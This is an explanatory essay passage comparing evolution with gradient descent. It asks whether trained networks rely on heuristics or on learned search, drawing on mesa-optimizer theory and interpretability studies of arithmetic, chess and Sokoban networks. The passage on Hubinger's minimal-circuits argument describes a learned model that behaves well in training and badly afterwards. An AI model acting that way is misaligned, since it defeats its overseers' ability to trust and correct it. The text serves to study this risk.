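Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined evolutionary selection and gradient descent in one experiment. They trained each network in a population by gradient descent, scored the trained networks and chose the best as parents. The offspring inherited mutated copies of their parents' weights from before this training, so learning could affect evolution only by changing which networks reproduced.

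In the first task, a network had to keep a pole upright on a moving platform. Gradient descent alone and ordinary mutation and selection both produced networks that balanced the pole for the maximum of 1,000 time steps. Before any learning, networks from 2,000 generations of the combined procedure balanced it for about 5 steps, no better than untrained networks, which lasted about 7. But their choices between left and right were consistent and overlapped with those of the successful networks.

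The second task was to learn the attributes of a set of plants and animals. Over 4,000 generations, the evolved starting weights never got better at it. But a network starting from the last generation's weights learned the task in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for one that hadn't evolved. With ordinary training, networks learned broad categories such as plants and animals before finer ones such as birds and fish. The most evolved networks learned all the levels at about the same time.

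These results support the idea that selection on what an animal achieves after learning can favour the ability to learn over inborn skill. They are less informative about general learning, because the networks faced the same task in evolution and in the final test. The comparison of 148 with 1,597 also leaves out the computation used in the 4,000 generations of evolution. The offspring inherited a complete set of starting weights, so the experiment didn't include a narrow genome.

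Training can also have an inner and an outer loop without evolution, as in the lever game. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computing on its inner loop than on its outer loop. Later work found that the method performed about as well with almost all of the inner loop removed. This suggests that a large inner loop is often unnecessary when the outer loop can put useful features directly into the weights, though it doesn't rule out networks that learn within an episode.

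### How far does the analogy go?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, use evolution to argue that a trained system may not pursue what its training rewarded. They point out that selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people use contraception. No early human had the information to calculate how many descendants they would leave, but simple rules, such as desires for food, sex and company, worked nearly as well. These desires persisted in conditions where they no longer led to children.

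Whether training would install rules in the same way depends on the differences described above. A language model's weights can hold a good account of reproductive success, which a 750-megabyte genome can hardly spell out. But a network can represent a goal without acting on it. Developers can also train on situations that never arose during evolution. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope replies to the example of people's taste for ice cream that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not penalise the desire for it. Developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it. Yudkowsky instead expects gradient descent to make the problem harder, because he regards it as blunter than evolution.

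Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish the two processes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they stress that human love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks. AI systems learn from human text and artificial problems, and never had to find mates or cooperate in hunter-gatherer bands.

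Some critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding, because a breeder chooses both the environment and the trait to reward. People bred dogs for good behaviour around humans, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprompted. Breeding is closer to training than natural selection is in that people set the goal. It is no closer in credit assignment or in how much information can be passed on, since breeders still choose among whole animals, and those animals still pass on a genome.

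Defenders of the evolution analogy can reply that the core of the argument doesn't depend on evolution. A low loss shows that a network behaves well on its training examples, but many different mechanisms could produce that behaviour. A system can therefore be as-if optimal without being an optimizer, and this distinction applies to any process that scores outcomes. The forum discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists resemblances between evolved and trained systems, and puts the emergence of inner optimizers among the more tenuous ones. The analogy can suggest that a trained network might contain simple rules or an internal search, but we can't use it to determine which of them a particular network contains.

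### Several types at once

A population can also explore in several directions at once. Grimmer imagines a maze of genotypes in which every corridor is equally fit, the walls are fatal, and fitter genotypes lie beyond the only exit. A single lineage has no fitness gradient to follow, so it can find the exit only by wandering at random. A large population spreads along all the corridors through mutation, so it reaches the exit as soon as its fastest lineage does.

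A single network trained by gradient descent is like the single lineage. Training can end in different places, as it did for the 1,000 identically trained networks in the lever game, but each run reaches only one of them. Developers can train several networks and keep the best, but this is expensive for large models. A population is therefore better able to find a complex mechanism when some of the steps toward it bring no immediate benefit, which partly offsets the population's poor credit assignment.

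The spread of a population also affects which solutions survive. When mutation rates are high, a type that tolerates mutation can displace a fitter one that mutation easily harms. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. Grimmer reports that Kucharavy and colleagues connect it with the flat regions of the loss where gradient descent can settle. Simple rules often tolerate wide variation in their settings, as Zhang and Geisler's search rules did, so selection for tolerance could favour them in both populations and networks. But a large mechanism with redundant parts may tolerate just as much variation.

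Populations can also keep different types indefinitely if each type's success depends on how common the others are. Suppose a searcher always finds food worth 10 and spends 4 searching, which leaves 6. A follower spends nothing but eats only if there is a searcher nearby to follow, so it averages 10 × the share of searchers. If 90% of the animals search, followers average 9 and become more common. If 30% search, followers average 3 and become rarer. The mixture is stable at 60% searchers, where both types average 6.

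In an evolving population, a simple rule can survive because other individuals do the elaborate thinking. A network trained on fixed data has no other individuals to rely on, and its loss on an example doesn't depend on how many other networks predict that example well. Its weights can hold several strategies, but a strategy persists only if it helps that network. The closest parallel is training in which networks play against each other or against copies of themselves, because a strategy's success then depends on what the others do.

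### Good years and bad years

The seventh prediction is that shared risk favours rules with steady returns, because a risk that all members share can wipe out a population. Suppose animals using an optimizer multiply by 3 in a good year and by 0.3 in a bad one, because careful planning backfires when conditions collapse. Animals using a heuristic multiply by 1.5 in a good year and by 1.2 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally common and affect every animal at once.

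| Strategy | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Growth over ten good and ten bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 3 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.95 | 0.35-fold |
| Heuristic | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 357-fold |

The geometric mean is the square root of the two multipliers' product, √(3 × 0.3) for the optimizer and √(1.5 × 1.2) for the heuristic. It determines long-run growth because each year's multiplier applies to the population left from the year before. After 10 good and 10 bad years, 1,000 optimizers shrink to about 350, while 1,000 heuristic users grow to 357,000. The optimizers finish ahead only if more than two-thirds of the years are good, which happens in about 6% of 20-year histories. Averaged over all possible histories, the optimizers still grow far more, 22,000-fold compared with 404-fold, because a few extremely lucky histories account for most of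 that average.

The result depends on the risk being shared. If each animal had its own good or bad luck, half the optimizers would do well every year and the population would grow 1.65-fold. Grimmer's equations cover both cases because they average fitness within a generation and multiply it across generations.

Even when risk is shared, selection can favour keeping both strategies, with the riskier optimizer in the minority. If one-sixth of a lineage's offspring use the optimizer and the rest use the heuristic, the lineage multiplies by 1.75 in good years and 1.05 in bad ones. Its geometric mean is 1.36, slightly higher than that of the heuristic alone.

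The following comparison with AI training is an inference from the formulas, because none of the network experiments described so far tested shared risk of this kind. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected reward, which is an arithmetic mean. If the optimizer's rewards are 3 and 0.3 and the heuristic's are 1.5 and 1.2, training favours the optimizer, because its average reward is 1.65 and the heuristic's is 1.35. A bad episode doesn't reduce the number of networks that start the next one. Even if gains multiply within an episode and the reward is the final amount, the expected reward favours the optimizer, although the optimizer usually ends up behind the heuristic.

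A designer can reverse this by rewarding the logarithm of the final amount. The optimizer then averages −0.05 per round and the heuristic 0.29. Training may also favour the steadier option by accident, because after a few bad results a network tries the risky option less often and has fewer chances to learn that this option has the higher average. Better exploration would remove this bias.

Pretraining uses a criterion much closer to the lineage's. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so minimising the average loss maximises the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.05 the other half, while another always gives it 0.4. The erratic model has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.475, but its geometric mean is 0.21. Its average loss is therefore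 1.55, compared with 0.92 for the steady model, so training favours the steady one.

Pretraining penalizes overconfidence about the next token, but it doesn't teach a model to prefer safe actions. For example, a model that predicts a gambler's moves well should give a high probability to a reckless bet if the gambler usually makes one.

The seventh prediction fails for ordinary reinforcement learning, and for pretraining it holds only as a claim about the probabilities a model assigns. It could hold for actions if a designer rewarded the logarithm of compounding gains or penalised ruin heavily enough. Companies and customers who abandon a model after one disaster also apply something like the criterion that evolution applies to lineages, but only to finished models.

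## Do trained networks contain rules of thumb, or do they search?

The analogy with evolution leaves open whether a particular network relies on simple rules or on an internal search. Theorists have worked out what kinds of training should favour each. Other researchers have looked inside trained networks and found collections of partial rules in language models that do arithmetic, and something close to search in networks that play games.

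### Searching during training or afterwards

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, but many of the networks it produces are like bottle caps and don't search. Training could also produce a network that searches over plans while it runs, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer.

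They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Picking one move out of 16 therefore takes 4 bits. Either training supplies the bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network supplies them on the spot by searching. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Producing a network that can do x bits of search uses up f(x) of training's bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. The total for each situation is

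(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that makes this largest. One more bit of internal search is worthwhile as long as it uses up fewer than N of training's bits. The table shows this with invented numbers, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of internal search (x) | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without internal search |
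|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Internal search adds almost nothing when there are 10 kinds of situation, but with 1,000 it supplies all the optimization, and training works best when it is devoted entirely to the ability to search.

Dridi and Lehmann's model of an animal with too few memory slots has much the same structure, although their animal learns from experience and doesn't search over options. An animal also uses resources every time it thinks, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' formula counts only the training needed to produce the search. That suits a standard forward pass, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic, although the network's size still limits x. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that no response works in two situations, and that producing an internal search is about equally hard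 in every environment.

They also made a forecast about chess, where the best programs in 2019 combined a network's learned heuristics with a hand-written search procedure. If a plain network could be trained to play well without that procedure, they argued, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which explores sequences of possible moves and replies.

### Short programs and fast programs

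Besides diversity, the tendency of training to find simple solutions can favour a learned optimizer, because a search procedure can be a short way to describe complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a long maze. A method for finding a path through any maze takes much less space to describe than a list of every correct turn. Under enough pressure for short descriptions, training on a single maze could produce a network that solves all mazes.

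The experiments with urns and Markov chains partly support this, since small transformers often learned a general solution before they stored particular tasks. But that solution only counted past observations and did not search. A preference for short descriptions favours search only when search is the shortest general method available.

Hubinger and colleagues note that the narrow genome pushes evolution toward compact mechanisms such as search, and that gradient descent lacks this pressure. Gradient descent may also be unlikely to reach a search procedure, because the procedure may not help until much of it is in place. They think learned optimizers are more likely in networks that carry information from one step to the next, because these networks have more time to finish a long computation.

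A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect. It favors doing the work during training and storing the results as heuristics, just as an animal does better with a simple rule when every moment of thought lowers its fitness. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can ever be a learned optimizer. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of logic gates.

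Evan Hubinger later argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that pressure for speed might not rule out internal search. Suppose the task is to classify images based on the training examples supplied with them. A table of answers grows with every new problem, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If each stored answer took 100 gates and the learning procedure took a million, the learning procedure would be smaller for more than 10,000 problems. The smallest circuit would then have to learn as it ran, by searching through possible models. The pressure for speed applies to this search, not to the model it finds. Hubinger's main worry was that this model could behave well in training and badly afterwards.

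One commenter objected that the fastest program would leave out the search and contain its result directly, and that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write that program, not because learning is fast. Hubinger replied that he would be surprised if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table can't cover infinitely many inputs, but still expected good heuristics to be faster than search. Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows how to combine many tasks into one while preserving any bad behaviour of the smallest circuit. Whether fast programs search at all remains a matter of intuition.

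In a standard network, depth limits running time without penalizing it, so it rules out only searches that need more consecutive steps than there are layers. In theory, many networks could therefore use either rules of thumb or search, and researchers have to look inside them to find out which they use.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four language models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". None of the models had extra training in arithmetic. The main model, Llama3-8B, represents every number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, and the study used only problems whose answers fell within that range.

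They located the relevant parts with activation patching. They ran the model on one sum and, partway through, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17. If this changed the answer, the component carried information that the answer depended on. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these sums. Within the middle and late layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

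Most of these units followed partial rules, which can give the answer only in combination. One unit was active for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to a range of values for one of the numbers in the problem, or to whether a number was even. To invent an example of how rules combine, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 and another for answers ending in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178, and one or two more rules would single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and could sort 91% of the important units into their categories of rules.

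To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the units belonging to one kind of rule. Accuracy on sums that matched the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Switching off the units associated with a particular sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units associated with other rules. The model had no fewer relevant rules when it made mistakes, but those rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

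The rules also appeared early. Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of Pythia from many points in its training, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000. The final set of rules formed gradually. Units that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution at each point. Switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers therefore found no sign that an exact method came before the rules or later replaced them.

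Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule by looking at patterns of activity, so the categories may reflect human ideas more than the network's own organisation. The result may also depend on how numbers are split into tokens. People add in columns because they can see the digits separately, but a model that receives 226 as one token doesn't get separate digits. The researchers accept that models given one digit at a time might work differently.

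### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Comparing lengths takes less calculation than subtraction, but here too there is an exact method, which is to convert both lengths to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. They measured how close each comparison was with

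margin = log(first number) − log(second number) + log(first unit) − log(second unit).

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms are 2.04 and 0.08 for the numbers and −2 and 0 for the units. The margin is therefore −0.04, and the negative sign means that 1.2 m is longer. The models were accurate when the margin was far from zero and made many more mistakes as it approached zero.

Failing on close comparisons doesn't by itself show that the models use heuristics, because a noisy exact method would fail on them too. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tested which facts about a comparison best predicted how strongly the model preferred one answer. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close comparisons are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

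| Facts used to predict the model's preference | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

In close comparisons, crude cues explained most of the model's preferences and the exact margin explained almost none. For example, 110 cm has the larger number but 1.2 m has the larger unit, so a model that weighs these two cues can easily choose the wrong length.

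The researchers then trained a method to find the parts of the model's activity that corresponded to the difference in numbers and the difference in units. They replaced those parts with the values from other comparisons and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This worked better than the same procedure with the two lengths converted to a common scale. But adding the two exact differences gives the exact margin, so the result is also compatible with a correct calculation that never converts the units. The evidence that the model combines the cues crudely comes from the table. Sasaki and colleagues state that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism, and they offer weighted cues as a simple description that predicts the model's answers.

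### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and chooses a move in one forward pass, yet its rating on the website Lichess was over 2,600. Hubinger and colleagues had speculated about a similar case.

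The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. Each had one winning line, made up of a move, the opponent's reply and a further move. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so they could test whether the activity for the square where the further move would end held information about that move. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, and patched the resulting activity into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square of the further move in the tenth layer lowered the network's confidence in the right first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares had a smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

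Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. When they set its value to zero, leaving about 1.5 million similar values unchanged, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. A simple program could read the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from the activity of an untrained copy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, identified more such connections in the same network.

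This shows look-ahead along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search must. They also picked positions that were likely to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often it matters in ordinary play.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that look-ahead and rules of thumb can conflict inside this network. The researchers worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped calculating at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the network's final choice was a different move. The same tests showed look-ahead in these puzzles too. Most of the winning lines involved giving up a piece, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

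The researchers suspected that the late layers contained a general preference for safe play. When they altered the activity at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and to miss 129 that it had previously solved. The training objective did not cause these failures, because Leela's network learns to match the results of the search program, which would have put an average of 93% of its effort into the correct move in these positions. Safe play is probably a sensible rule in the games the network trained on, and it carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

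### Plans in a network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, researchers trained a recurrent network on the game by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search program or a model of what its moves would do. The network had three layers that ran three times before each move, and it carried information over from one move to the next. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it planned.

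Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for those plans in such a network. They trained simple models, known as probes, to use the network's activity at each square to predict the direction from which the player would later arrive there and the direction in which a box would leave. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had more time.

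To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that its plan followed the long route. The network then moved the player along the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size had this effect in roughly a third of cases or fewer. During training, the readable plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra time.

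*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which produces several plans, evaluates them and picks the best. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could predict the network's box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They did not find a search, but had low confidence in this negative result.

The researchers also noticed that the player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Every step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the network's plan improved 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers forced the network to wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Networks trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving often stood still instead. So the network gives up reward to gain computing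 time. Finishing a level is worth 10, so a six-step delay increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 6 percentage points. The biologists' inequality therefore applies to this trained network, although the penalty is on moves in the game and not on arithmetic.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the weights. The network keeps 96 grids of activity, each with one value per square, and 59 of them record planned movements in particular directions. Erasing what these 59 had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time, both from the boxes and from the targets. Walls add negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so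 another route can replace it. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Based on this account, the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled the network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same main parts in four other networks trained from different starting points.

The researchers conclude that their network is a learned optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it. The network produces alternative routes and selects among them, but it is less clear that it scores them against an explicit objective. The reward favours short routes, but the values in the grids don't measure length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Whether this way of selecting routes counts as pursuing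 an objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

### Does the pattern fit the predictions?

At first sight, the evidence fits the evolutionary models. The model that did sums worked with a limited range of numbers and had to answer at once, and researchers found partial rules in it. In chess and Sokoban, where each move opens up many others, the networks had learned to look ahead. The network that could repeat its calculations the most also made the longest plans.

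But arithmetic fits the fifth prediction badly. The language models had many overlapping rules, each covering a large number of sums, rather than a table of every sum or the schoolbook procedure that should replace it. Gradient descent may explain this better than storage does, because each partial rule reduces the error a little when it appears, while half of a carrying procedure may not help. The gradual growth of the rules in Pythia is consistent with this explanation, but Nikankin and colleagues did not test it.

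Chess doesn't fit neatly either, since Leela's network looks ahead without repeating any layer. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a Sokoban network without recurrence. Leela's fifteen layers were enough to look ahead to a later move, whereas the recurrent Sokoban network could plan dozens of moves, spreading the work over several steps. Repeating a computation may therefore affect how far a network looks ahead more than whether it looks ahead.

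The comparison has other weaknesses. Each game network trained on a single game, while arithmetic was a small part of what the language models learned. Leela's network learned to reproduce the results of a search program, which could encourage look-ahead. This doesn't apply to the Sokoban networks, which learned from rewards alone. Researchers also looked for look-ahead in difficult puzzles and for rules in simple sums. Applying the same tests to easy and hard positions in one network would better show when each mechanism appears.

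### Searching in text

A language model can also search by writing. It can try one approach, reach a contradiction and start again, using the text as a memory for intermediate results. A long answer takes thousands of forward passes, and each pass might use only heuristics even when the model is searching over the answer as a whole. If a model can't reliably compute 226 − 68 in one step, it can write that 226 − 60 is 166 and then that 166 − 8 is 158, and partial rules are more likely to get each of those steps right.

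Sasaki and colleagues saw this difference when they tried a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on their comparisons. It often converted the units correctly in its written working, sometimes in both directions. When one quantity was far larger than the other, it might note this and answer. The researchers examined only a few outputs and did not study the model's internal activity. Their findings about weighted cues therefore apply to short, immediate answers and don't show that models must fail on close comparisons when they can write out their working.

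In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks to consist of tuned heuristics because developers used far more computing to train a model than to run it. Reasoning models change that assumption because they do much more of their work at run time, through long written reasoning. A length penalty on that reasoning penalises running time, so by the 2019 argument it should push models back towards stored heuristics where these are good enough. The penalty doesn't apply to a search within a single forward pass, because that uses no extra tokens.

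### Why good behaviour cannot decide

A network can choose the same move by using a stored pattern or by calculating the move's consequences. A large enough table of answers would match a perfect optimizer on any finite set of tests. Testing a network on new problems rules out a plain table but not a collection of heuristics, because the partial rules for arithmetic also apply to sums that the model never saw in training. If a network solves more levels when given extra time, that is stronger evidence of planning, but Bush and colleagues point out that other mechanisms might produce the same improvement, so they examined the network's activity.

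Poor performance doesn't show whether a network searches, either. Leela's network missed some checkmates that its earlier layers had found, so an observer who saw only its moves might conclude that it could not look ahead.

A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict the player's own movements fairly well, but altering the activity it identified changed the player's next move as intended only 7% of the time. The direct reading of the weights in 2025 suggested that this was partly because the probes had also picked up activity that merely accompanied the plan. An intervention that changes behaviour as predicted is better evidence than a successful probe, but the comparison of lengths shows that the result can still fit more than one mechanism.

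The most convincing case is the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million weights. Researchers could describe the procedure in its weights, interrupt it at several points and extend it to larger boards. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, language models are far more complex, but the procedures researchers have explained in them so far are simpler than this one.
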